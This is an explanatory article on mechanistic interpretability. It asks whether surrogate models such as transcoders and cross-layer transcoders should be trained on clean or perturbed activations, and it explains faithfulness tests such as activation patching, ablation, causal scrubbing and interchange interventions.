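# Should interpretability surrogates be trained on clean or perturbed model activations?

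## Surrogate models and the activations they learn from

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal values and weights produce its outputs. Studying a language model directly is hard because it has millions or billions of weights, and few of its individual parts correspond to anything a person would recognize. Researchers therefore often train a simpler, more readable component, called a *surrogate*, to imitate one part of the network, then put it in that part's place and study the result. The unmodified network is the *original model*, and the same network with one or more parts replaced by surrogates is a *replacement model*.

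Researchers training a surrogate must choose its inputs and target outputs. The inputs can come from the original model or from a replacement model in which earlier surrogates have already introduced small errors. The target can be the original layer's output or whatever output makes the final prediction correct. Surrogates trained with different choices can perform about equally well on ordinary text but learn rather different things, and the explanations researchers draw from them will differ too.

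### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates step by step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running vector, the *residual stream*, as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to. A standard layer has two parts, and each adds its output to the stream:

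h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part carries information between positions, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can come to depend on a name at its start. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂: one matrix expands the vector, a simple nonlinear function σ acts on every entry, and another matrix brings the result back to the original size. The entries in the middle are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. (Real models also rescale the vector before each part, a step that these formulas leave out.)

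*Activations* are the values that all these parts produce on a given text, whereas the weights are the same for every text. Each part adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the activation at any depth is the initial embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier parts wrote. This makes the model easy to take apart, but it also means that if a surrogate in layer 3 makes a small error, the error stays in the stream and reaches later layers. Below, h stands for *clean activations*, the values inside the original model with nothing swapped or edited, and ĥ stands for *perturbed activations*, the values at the same place after something upstream has changed.

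### From neurons to transcoders

Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. This makes neurons difficult to use as the units of an explanation, although they are the natural choice because the model already has them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a prominent account of why this happens. On this account, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and one neuron takes part in many features. This can work because few features are active at the same time, which keeps interference between them rare and small.

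A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to undo the overlap. It takes an activation h, computes a much longer vector of feature values z = ReLU(Ah + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the activation as Dz + c. Training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping few features active. Early SAEs penalized the sum of the feature values; later designs keep only the k largest, or learn a threshold for each feature. Sparsity makes the result readable, because a person can look through fifty active features and the texts on which each one fires, but not through thousands of neurons. Researchers usually measure sparsity by *L0*, the average number of features active on an input, where lower means sparser.

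An SAE describes what an activation contains. It doesn't show how the nonlinear neurons of an MLP turn one activation into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish last names, found before an MLP, that drives another feature after it. An experiment on one sentence can establish this link for that sentence, but not whether English last names would have had the same effect or whether the Polish feature matters on other inputs.

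Their remedy is the *transcoder*, which looks like an SAE but has a different target. It reads the MLP's input x and must produce the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − S(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = ReLU(Ax + b) and S(x) = Dz + c

The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. The dot product depends only on weights, so it is the same for every input. This lets researchers trace a *circuit*, a network of features that together produce some behavior, without redoing the analysis for each sentence. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter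 model, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues extended the design to the *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, whereas a per-layer transcoder's features write only to the output of their own layer. The CLT's approximation of the MLP output at layer k is therefore a sum over layers, D(1→k)z(1) + … + D(k→k)z(k). All layers are trained together to minimize the sum of their squared errors plus a sparsity penalty. The resulting circuits are shorter because a feature that matters at ten layers doesn't have to appear ten times.

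Researchers can test explanations of this kind by experiment. If a circuit uses a feature for Texas to name the state's capital, they can replace that feature with one for California and check whether the model now answers "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this case to point out that the circuit primarily explains the surrogate, and explains the original model only if the surrogate is faithful to it. The same applies to every surrogate.

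### Measuring the fit

The most direct measure of a surrogate is its *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between its output and the original layer's, often as a share of the total variance. But a layer's output is only an intermediate result, and an error in a direction that later layers ignore costs nothing. So researchers also run the whole replacement model. *Cross-entropy degradation* is the rise in its loss on real text: how much worse it predicts the actual next token than the original does. *KL divergence* compares the two models' predictions with each other,

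KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)),

where p(t) is the original's probability for token t and q(t) the replacement's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A replacement model could have no cross-entropy degradation at all and still make different mistakes from the original, in which case the KL divergence would be above zero.

Reconstruction and output measures can rank surrogates differently. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active MLP neurons of the model Gemma 3 4B on each input and trained a linear map to correct their combined output. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but the reconstruction error was still substantially higher. The map's training loss included KL divergence, which presumably helped. Apparently some of what a transcoder reproduces of a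 layer's output makes little difference to the model's predictions.

The number of parts replaced at once also matters. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT for that model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of prompts. These were moderately hard prompts, which the original model all answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Part of the gap has to do with training. The CLT learned only from the original model's activations, h, but in the replacement model it runs on activations that its own earlier outputs have already altered, ĥ, so errors can compound from layer to layer.

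To get around this for a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and add the missing error back in at each layer, which makes the outputs match exactly. They point out that the surrogate may still use different mechanisms from the original model. Two systems can produce the same output on a prompt but respond differently when someone changes a value inside both. A surrogate is *faithful under interventions* when the same change has the same effect in the surrogate and the original. Researchers check this with methods such as activation patching and causal scrubbing, which overwrite internal values and compare the results.

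### Two choices, four objectives

Suppose a surrogate S is trained to stand in for one layer m of the original model. Choosing between clean and perturbed activations involves two decisions. The first is whether S reads the clean activations h or the perturbed activations ĥ, and the second is what S must produce. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls the first an important design choice. Combining the two decisions gives three ways to match a layer, and a fourth objective doesn't use the layer's output as a target.

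- **Clean matching**, ‖S(h) − m(h)‖². Input and target both come from the original model. The standard losses for transcoders and CLTs have this form, and since nothing in them depends on other surrogates, a researcher can record the activations once and reuse them.
- **Corrective matching**, ‖S(ĥ) − m(h)‖². The surrogate reads the perturbed value but must produce what the original layer outputs on the clean one. It has to undo the upstream error along the way.
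- **Response matching**, ‖S(ĥ) − m(ĥ)‖². The surrogate reads the perturbed value and must produce what the original layer would output on that same value. This requires running m again on every ĥ during training.
- **End-to-end training**, KL(p ‖ q) on the final output. Here p is the next-token distribution of the original model and q that of the replacement model. No term says what should happen in between.

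(The remaining combination, reading h and producing m(ĥ), would train a surrogate to add upstream errors to a clean signal, which has no obvious use.)

Clean matching and response matching both penalize the gap between S(u) and m(u) at an input u, and a surrogate identical to m would satisfy both perfectly. They differ only in which inputs they use in training. When a sparse surrogate cannot fit m everywhere, that choice also determines where it fits best.

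Corrective matching is different in kind, because it asks S for the output that m gives on some other input. With squared error and unlimited capacity, the best possible corrective surrogate is

S(u) = E[m(h) | ĥ = u],

the average clean output over all the cases in which the perturbed input happens to be u. The difference between this and m(u) is *compensation*: a learned correction for the errors of other surrogates, which is no part of what the original layer computes.

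In practice researchers mix these objectives. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates for the changes that reasoning training had made to a model's MLPs. Their surrogates run on the replacement model's own states. One term of the loss, ‖ĥ − h‖²/‖h‖² summed over layers, pulls those states back towards the original model's. This term is corrective in form, but the full loss also includes the KL divergence of the final output. Shi and colleagues describe a version of end-to-end training for SAEs, which puts the rebuilt activation back into the model and trains on the change in the output distribution, optionally with terms for later activations.

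### A layer that doubles its input

An example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how much the objectives can differ. Suppose the original layer doubles its input, so m(h) = 2h. An upstream surrogate, already trained and frozen, outputs 80 percent of the correct value, so ĥ = 0.8h. The new surrogate is a line through zero, S(u) = bu, and training has to find the slope b. In the last row of the table, the upstream surrogate is trained too, so it outputs ah, where the slope a is also learned.

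| | Training loss | Slope b | Output of the replacement model | Output with the middle value set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | none | 2 | 2h (original model) | 2 |
| Clean matching | (bh − 2h)² | 2 | 1.6h | 2 |
| Response matching | (0.8bh − 1.6h)² | 2 | 1.6h | 2 |
| Corrective matching | (0.8bh − 2h)² | 2.5 | 2h | 2.5 |
| End-to-end, both parts trained | KL on the final output | any b with ab = 2 | 2h | b |

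The corrective surrogate performs best when judged by output. It reproduces the original output exactly, while clean matching and response matching fall 20 percent short because they copy the layer correctly and so pass along the upstream error.

The last column reverses the order. Here a researcher sets the value between the two parts to 1 in both models. The original and the surrogates from clean and response matching all give 2, but the corrective surrogate gives 2.5 because it still corrects for an error that the edit removed. Similarly, restoring the original upstream part makes the corrective surrogate output 2.5h. A researcher who reads the slope off this surrogate will wrongly report that the original layer multiplies by 2.5.

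One could defend the corrective surrogate by saying that the replacement model merely uses different units, so that 0.8 in its middle means what 1 means in the original. A fair test would then set the value to 0.8, and the output would be 2, as it should be. This defense works here because the upstream error is the same constant factor on every input. In a real model, we would expect the error to vary from one input to the next, and then no single change of units would translate an edit from one model to the other.

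With end-to-end training of both parts, even the size of the discrepancy is open. Suppose the final distribution depends one-to-one on the layer's output. The KL divergence is then zero whenever the product of the slopes is 2. The pair a = 1, b = 2 qualifies, and so do 0.8 and 2.5, 4 and 0.5, or −1 and −2. Set the middle value to 1, and these replacement models return 2, 2.5, 0.5 and −2. In the last of them, raising the middle value lowers the output, the opposite of what happens in the original. A sparsity penalty might favor one pair over another, but not because it is closer to the original's middle value. (If the upstream surrogate stays frozen at 0.8, the end-to-end solution is unique, and it is the corrective slope of 2.5.)

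### A layer that takes the absolute value

Clean and response matching gave the same slope above because the layer is a straight line, so a line that fits the clean data is right everywhere else. Now suppose the layer is m(h) = |h| and h is never negative on ordinary text. The surrogate S(u) = u then fits the clean data perfectly. The true function needs two features, ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), but the second never fires on clean data, so learning it would not reduce the clean-matching loss.

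Now suppose an upstream error changes the input from 0.05 to −0.1. The surrogate outputs −0.1, whereas the original layer would output 0.1. Clean matching provided no training target for this input. Response matching would have included such inputs in training, with a target of 0.1 for this one. Corrective matching would have used a target of 0.05, the absolute value of the correct input.

The same gap appears when a researcher sets the value to −0.1 by hand, even with no upstream surrogate. Response matching closes the gap only within the range of its training inputs. If upstream errors never push the value below −0.2, an edit to −3 is outside the training range of a surrogate trained with response matching, just as it is for one trained on clean data.

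Repeated data, like missing data, can make a clean fit go wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on the absolute value function with inputs of both signs, but repeated one data point, in one run about 5 percent of the time. The transcoder developed a feature that fires on that point and outputs the memorized answer, which reduces the sparsity penalty by using fewer active features but has no counterpart in the function itself. Olah worries that because a transcoder models a computation, a good fit can hide a different mechanism that generalizes differently, whereas an SAE models a representation and only needs a readable description that fits the activations. He also thinks the damage is limited, because each transcoder has to produce the true value after a single nonlinear step, which leaves much less room for a different mechanism than a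 whole network would have.

In these small cases, anyone can check a surrogate against the original's formula. A transcoder for a real language model typically has between 20 and 200 features active on each token, out of many thousands, and no known formula for the layer's mechanism exists to compare them with. Which training objective, then, produces explanations that stay true of the original model when someone changes a value inside it?

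## How faithfulness under interventions is tested

Researchers need a test that distinguishes a surrogate that copies the model's computation from one that copies only its answers. Agreement on ordinary text isn't enough, because ordinary text produces only some of a network's possible states. For instance, the surrogate S(u) = u and the layer |h| agree on every positive input but differ on negative ones.

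In an early demonstration, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. They scored the models on closing brackets whose matching opening brackets were at least 10 positions earlier. The second layer's attention finds the matching bracket by comparing a vector from the current position (the query) with a vector from each earlier position (the keys). The researchers simplified these vectors either by keeping only the few directions with the most variation or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a set of cluster centers. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training sequences.

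With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket pattern had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right, so someone who studied the simplified model would have predicted failures that the original didn't have. A different simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, was slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than those in training. Someone who studied that version would have missed a few of the original's failures.

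Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when tested on JavaScript, PHP or Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. On these predictions, simplifying one attention head cut agreement with the original model to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on an unfamiliar language. Friedman and colleagues suggest that more varied fitting data would help in some cases. But a feature that is essential for generalization can account for little of the variation, and the simplification then drops it even when the data contain it. The models were small, and none of the simplifications was a transcoder, but clean matching runs the same risk because it also fits a surrogate to one particular collection of activations.

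Friedman and colleagues changed the text. The tests below change values inside the network.

### Activation patching

In *activation patching*, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another. A standard example is a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". The researcher first runs the model on this sentence, the source, and stores its activations. Next comes a base prompt with the names changed so that the model no longer prefers "Mary". The researcher then runs the base prompt again, overwrites one activation with the stored one, and checks how far the preference for "Mary" comes back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as

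recovery = (g_patched − g_base) / (g_source − g_base),

cut off at 0 and 1, where g is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. To test a surrogate, the researcher makes the same overwrite in the original model and the replacement model and compares what happens to the outputs.

After the overwrite, later parts of the model receive one value from the source run and everything else from the base run. Both are real activations, but the combination may never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from its center. They prove that exhaustive patching of this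 kind must leave the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which already contains every combination of coordinates. They also found that three common methods, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, produce activations further from the natural ones than natural ones are from each other.

This is harmless if the change lies in a direction v that the next weight matrix W ignores, because then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. But Grant and colleagues construct a harmful case. Their small network has three ReLU units and outputs class A whenever the units' outputs sum to more than zero. On natural inputs, either the first or the second unit fires for class A, no unit fires for class B, and the third unit never fires. They then add the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation, a common way of turning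 one class into another. The network outputs A as intended, but in one of the two class-B cases it does so solely because the third unit fires.

Suppose a surrogate for this network leaves out the third unit. Its clean-matching loss is zero, but after the same edit it still outputs class B while the original switches to A. It fails the test even though it contains everything the network uses on natural inputs. The omission doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know how the network normally recognizes class A, but one who uses the surrogate to predict the effect of steering the network with that difference vector will get it wrong.

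Researchers disagree about how often such cases spoil real experiments. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swaps along learned directions can produce the expected answer through a normally dormant direction, which they call an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that this definition also includes intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attribute the illusions seen in practice to Makelov and colleagues' training and evaluation methods.

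*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks for the problem by fitting a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to each component's clean activations. It flags a patched activation a if its Mahalanobis distance √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)), roughly the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is above 2. It labels a flagged activation harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the original effect. In d dimensions, a typical Gaussian sample already lies about √d from the mean, so for a large component a fixed cutoff of 2 would flag nearly every clean activation too. A small effect on one prompt also doesn't establish that a patch is harmless, since its effect can depend on context. Grant and colleagues extended their network so that the same edit gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

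### Ablation by zero, mean or resampled values

*Ablation* removes the information in an activation to test whether the model's output depends on it. The researcher replaces the activation with another value, usually chosen in one of three ways. In the table, μ is the activation's mean over a dataset, and v is its variance, the average squared distance from that mean.

| Replacement | What later parts receive | Average squared distance from the clean value | Does the value occur naturally? |
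|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | v + ‖μ‖² | often not |
| Mean | the same average on every input | v | not necessarily |
| Resampled | the activation from a random other input | 2v | yes, but on a different input |

A replacement activation can be "far from clean" because it is unlike any activation the model produces, or because it is far from the right value for the current input. The mean is the constant closest to the clean values, but if those values form a ring, it lies in the empty middle. A resampled activation is always one the model has produced before, but on average it is further than the mean from the right value for the current input.

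Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling because it matches the claim being tested. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the particular input. Zero and mean ablation are closer to testing a different claim, that the model would work equally well with the component deleted.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) still use mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models with most weights fixed at zero on Python code, then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. One such circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. To test whether the circuits were sufficient, they set all activations outside them to their means, and performance was preserved. To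 test whether the circuits were necessary, they ablated only the circuits, and performance was severely damaged. A circuit could pass one test and fail the other. For instance, it could be sufficient but not necessary if the model has a backup mechanism for the same task.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests the claim that a part is irrelevant. *Causal scrubbing* tests a full hypothesis about which part computes what. It resamples everything the hypothesis permits and checks whether the behavior persists.

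Suppose a model reads three numbers, and we hypothesize that part A computes whether the first number is above 3, part B whether the second is, and part D whether at least one of them is, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. Redwood Research's algorithm picks a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. If only the truth value at A matters, then replacing A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should make no difference, because 8 is also above 3. The algorithm therefore draws a random input that gives the same truth value at A as the reference, another that gives the same truth value at B, and any random input for C. It repeats this for whatever feeds into A and B, runs the model on the resulting mixture, and averages the loss over many runs. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should be about the same as the original model's.

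Later parts of the model receive activations from real inputs, but from many inputs at once. When Redwood Research tested explanations of a small transformer that classifies bracket strings as balanced or unbalanced, its most detailed hypothesis combined as many as 51 inputs in a single run. That hypothesis recovered 72 percent of performance, on a scale where 100 is the original loss and 0 is the loss with shuffled labels. For induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, the standard account recovered 35 percent and a more elaborate one recovered 86 percent. A few months later, one of the researchers commented on the post that they didn't really know what such numbers meant, or whether an explanation that recovered 50 percent was mostly right or basically wrong.

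The method also gives a test for surrogates. Any layer can be rewritten as its surrogate plus an error, m(h) = S(h) + (m(h) − S(h)). The hypothesis that the error is irrelevant allows the researcher to take it from some other input h′, so later layers receive

S(h) + m(h′) − S(h′).

Redwood Research tested estimates of attention outputs in this way. The result can differ from that of replacing the layer with the surrogate. If S is wrong by the same constant on every input, scrubbing restores the constant and S passes perfectly, but a replacement model lacks the constant and may perform worse as a result.

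Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis. It can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset. And when one part of a model applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses it, a hypothesis that leaves out the suppressing part can score too well on inputs where the rule works.

### Interchange interventions

*Interchange interventions* make matching swaps in two systems and compare the outputs. They come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarizes a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains them with a puzzle about two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Interchange interventions can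 test whether a neural network that solves the puzzle works the same way.

In one example, the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. The source input is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. The researcher copies the result for the second pair from the source to the base. In the algorithm, this changes "no match" to "match", and the answer becomes True. In the network, the researcher copies the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold the same result and checks whether the network's answer also becomes True. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

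If the base and source are the same input, the swap does nothing, so the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. This puzzle has 81 ordinary inputs but 6,561 combinations of base and source. A network that had memorized the 81 answers would match the algorithm on every ordinary input but would probably fail many of the swaps.

In the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, separate neurons handle the two pairs, so the state after the swap is the same one that an input of two pentagons and two triangles would produce. This is the box-shaped exception in Grant and colleagues' proof. In a trained language model, though, the internal values are correlated and less cleanly separated, so a swap will often create a combination that no text produces.

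With a surrogate there is also the problem of what counts as the same swap, because transcoder features don't exist as separate units in the original. Asiaee's formulation requires two translations, one from the original's states to the surrogate's and one from edits of the surrogate to edits of the original. A researcher might translate a change in a feature into a shift of the residual stream along the direction that the feature writes. The test then covers the surrogate and the translation together, and a failure may be the fault of either. (Researchers can also train on such swaps; Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as interchange intervention training.)

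### Why these tests reach beyond clean training data

All of these tests give some part of the model an input that it wouldn't have received on that text. Say an edit changes a layer's input from h to h + δ. The original responds with the change m(h + δ) − m(h), and the surrogate with S(h + δ) − S(h). The difference between these two responses is at most

‖S(h + δ) − m(h + δ)‖ + ‖S(h) − m(h)‖.

Clean matching makes the right-hand term small. The left-hand term is the response-matching error at the edited input, which clean matching doesn't measure unless h + δ resembles a clean activation from some other text. This happens, for example, when a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at one position with one from another sentence, because the next MLP surrogate then receives an ordinary clean activation. But the next attention layer combines it with positions from the original sentence,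 so later inputs no longer resemble clean activations.

Such a test measures how well a surrogate trained only on clean activations generalizes to inputs that its training left out. The surrogate may generalize well, particularly when δ is small, but some edits are very large. Grant and colleagues note that published experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15. Ameisen and colleagues ran perturbation tests of this sort on their cross-layer transcoders.

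### The verdict depends on the intervention

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters. They took circuits that earlier researchers had identified in language models and made alternatives of equal size by swapping some of the parts. They scored each circuit's faithfulness as the negative KL divergence between the original model's output and the circuit's on 100 prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled, set to its mean or set to zero. They also gave each circuit a behavior score on 100 other prompts, always using resampling. On most tasks, this score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. On Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, it was the share of valid completions.

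They call a pair of circuits misranked if the faithfulness score prefers the one with the worse behavior score. For pairs of rivals, the percentages were:

| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (Mary and John) | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring completion | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, the score with zero replacement was no better than a coin toss for choosing between circuits. In the pairs it misranked, the higher-ranked circuit's behavior score was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. But zero replacement isn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with its rivals, zero replacement misranked only 3.9 percent of pairs, while mean replacement misranked 33.9 percent.

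Resampling's low misranking rates are partly due to the behavior score also using resampling, so they don't show that resampling is the correct intervention. Even with this advantage, resampling misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method, among circuits found by automated search in the same four tasks.

Geng and colleagues trace the errors to *context distortion*, in which the parts inside the circuit keep computing, but on activations that the replacements have perturbed. To check this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held up on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so this result doesn't show how often a random restoration works. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent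 of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

Asiaee makes the choice of intervention part of the claim. Certified Interventional Fidelity requires the researcher to declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. Fidelity is one minus the average disagreement over both distributions, and the method gives the estimate a guaranteed margin of error. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a simple margin is √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), where α is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 tests and α = 0.05, the margin is about 0.03. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when they like them. This invalidates the simple margin, so Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often someone checks.

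Asiaee tried the method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using simplified versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every retained unit had probability p of having its value replaced with its value on another image, in both the original and the simplified network. At p = 0.1, several simplified networks could be certified as at least 90 percent faithful. The best had an estimated fidelity of 0.990 and needed only 64 tests. At p = 0.5, the same network scored 0.689, and none could be certified at 90 percent. The choice of disagreement measure also began to affect the scores at this level. One network scored 0.674 when Asiaee compared predicted digits and 0.578 when he used a capped KL divergence.

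A certificate therefore holds only for the declared family of interventions. It is also an average, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.99 could be wrong about every edit of some rare but important type. Asiaee says the method doesn't establish whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest.

### Prediction, response and correspondence

A researcher who calls a surrogate faithful could be making any of three claims:

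- The surrogate predicts the original model's outputs.
- It responds as the original does when someone edits both.
- Its parts correspond to parts of the original.

Cross-entropy degradation and KL divergence on ordinary text give evidence about how well a surrogate predicts the model's outputs. Patching, ablation and interchange interventions give evidence about whether it responds to edits as the model does, but only for the edits the researcher tried. A circuit diagram seems to imply that the surrogate's internal parts correspond to the model's, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

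*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that matching behavior cannot establish faithfulness. If two mechanisms give the same outputs in every test, both pass as faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. The essay accepts that intervening on the original model helps. In the Texas and California experiment, the original model produces the answer "Sacramento", not the surrogate, and a surrogate that misdescribed the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the edited features still come from the surrogate, so the essay holds that intervening reduces the problem without removing it.

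Finer interventions rule out more alternative explanations. For the layer that doubles its input, a single edit to the middle value was enough to tell the end-to-end solutions apart. An explanation in terms of parts can also predict behavior it wasn't fitted to. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole context. They predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The model did make this error, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

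How much finer interventions help also depends on the translation between the two systems. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear translation can align any algorithm with any network. If so, passing the test with such a translation is very weak evidence of faithfulness. Restricting the translation, for example to linear maps, makes a pass informative.

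Even if a surrogate agrees with its layer on every possible input, its features may not correspond to the layer's neurons. For example, the absolute value of u, written earlier as ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), also equals 2·ReLU(u) − u. The first version has two features, which are active for opposite signs of u, and the second has one feature plus a linear term. Because the two versions are the same function, no edit to the layer's input can distinguish them. An edit inside the layer could, but only if the researcher already knew which of the original's neurons to compare with which feature.

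## Matching clean activations layer by layer

Most researchers train transcoders by clean matching, which doesn't test how the surrogates behave inside a replacement model or after an edit. They hope that a surrogate that reproduces the original's values at every layer will also respond to changes as the original does. The argument for this is decent but has gaps, and the gaps seem larger for cross-layer transcoders.

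### Recording, shuffling and fitting

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they applied the procedure to Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. They ran the model on text and recorded the input and output of all 36 MLPs for each token. From each text they kept at most 512 random tokens and added them to a buffer of 163,840 tokens. For each training batch they drew 8,192 tokens at random from the buffer, then topped it up before the next draw, so every batch mixed tokens from many texts. Ameisen and colleagues, who store the activations on disk and shuffle them token by token, found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results.

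Zhuo and colleagues also rescaled the inputs and outputs of every layer to the same average length, so that no layer would dominate the loss. They discarded any token whose activations were more than 20 times longer than average at some layer. Nearly all of these were the first token of a text, so their surrogates were trained on almost none of the extreme values that occur there.

The loss is the squared error plus a sparsity term, with small variations. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images. The typical size of its MLP outputs varies by a factor of about 13, so they divided each squared error by the total variance of the output:

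loss = E‖MLP(x) − S(x)‖² / Var(MLP(x)) + λ E‖z‖₁

A given λ then has roughly the same effect in every layer. Their GPU couldn't hold all 32 transcoders and the image model at once, so they trained the transcoders in groups of at most six. Clean matching allows this because each per-layer transcoder's loss doesn't depend on the other transcoders.

### The cross-layer objective

The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) do depend on each other, because features from several layers add up to the approximation ŷ(k) of each MLP output y(k). Ameisen and colleagues minimize

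Σₖ ‖ŷ(k) − y(k)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · zᵢ),

where the second sum runs over all features i in all layers. The activation zᵢ of a feature comes from a JumpReLU, which sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Dᵢ is everything that feature i writes, with its vectors for all the layers joined end to end into one long vector. The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

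A feature at layer 9 reads the true residual stream during training, however badly the features before it have reconstructed their own layers.

The fit on clean inputs is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, a CLT with 30 million features and an average of 235 active per token had an error of 21.7 percent. The error also varies a lot with depth. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in each layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers and over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19.

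CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, since each feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-center GPU.

### One step at a time

The best argument for clean matching is Olah's reason for thinking the damage is limited. Each transcoder has to produce the true value after a single nonlinear step, and the next one starts again from the true value. He compares this to sorting algorithms. There are many ways to sort a list, but two programs whose memory must match after every operation are probably running the same algorithm.

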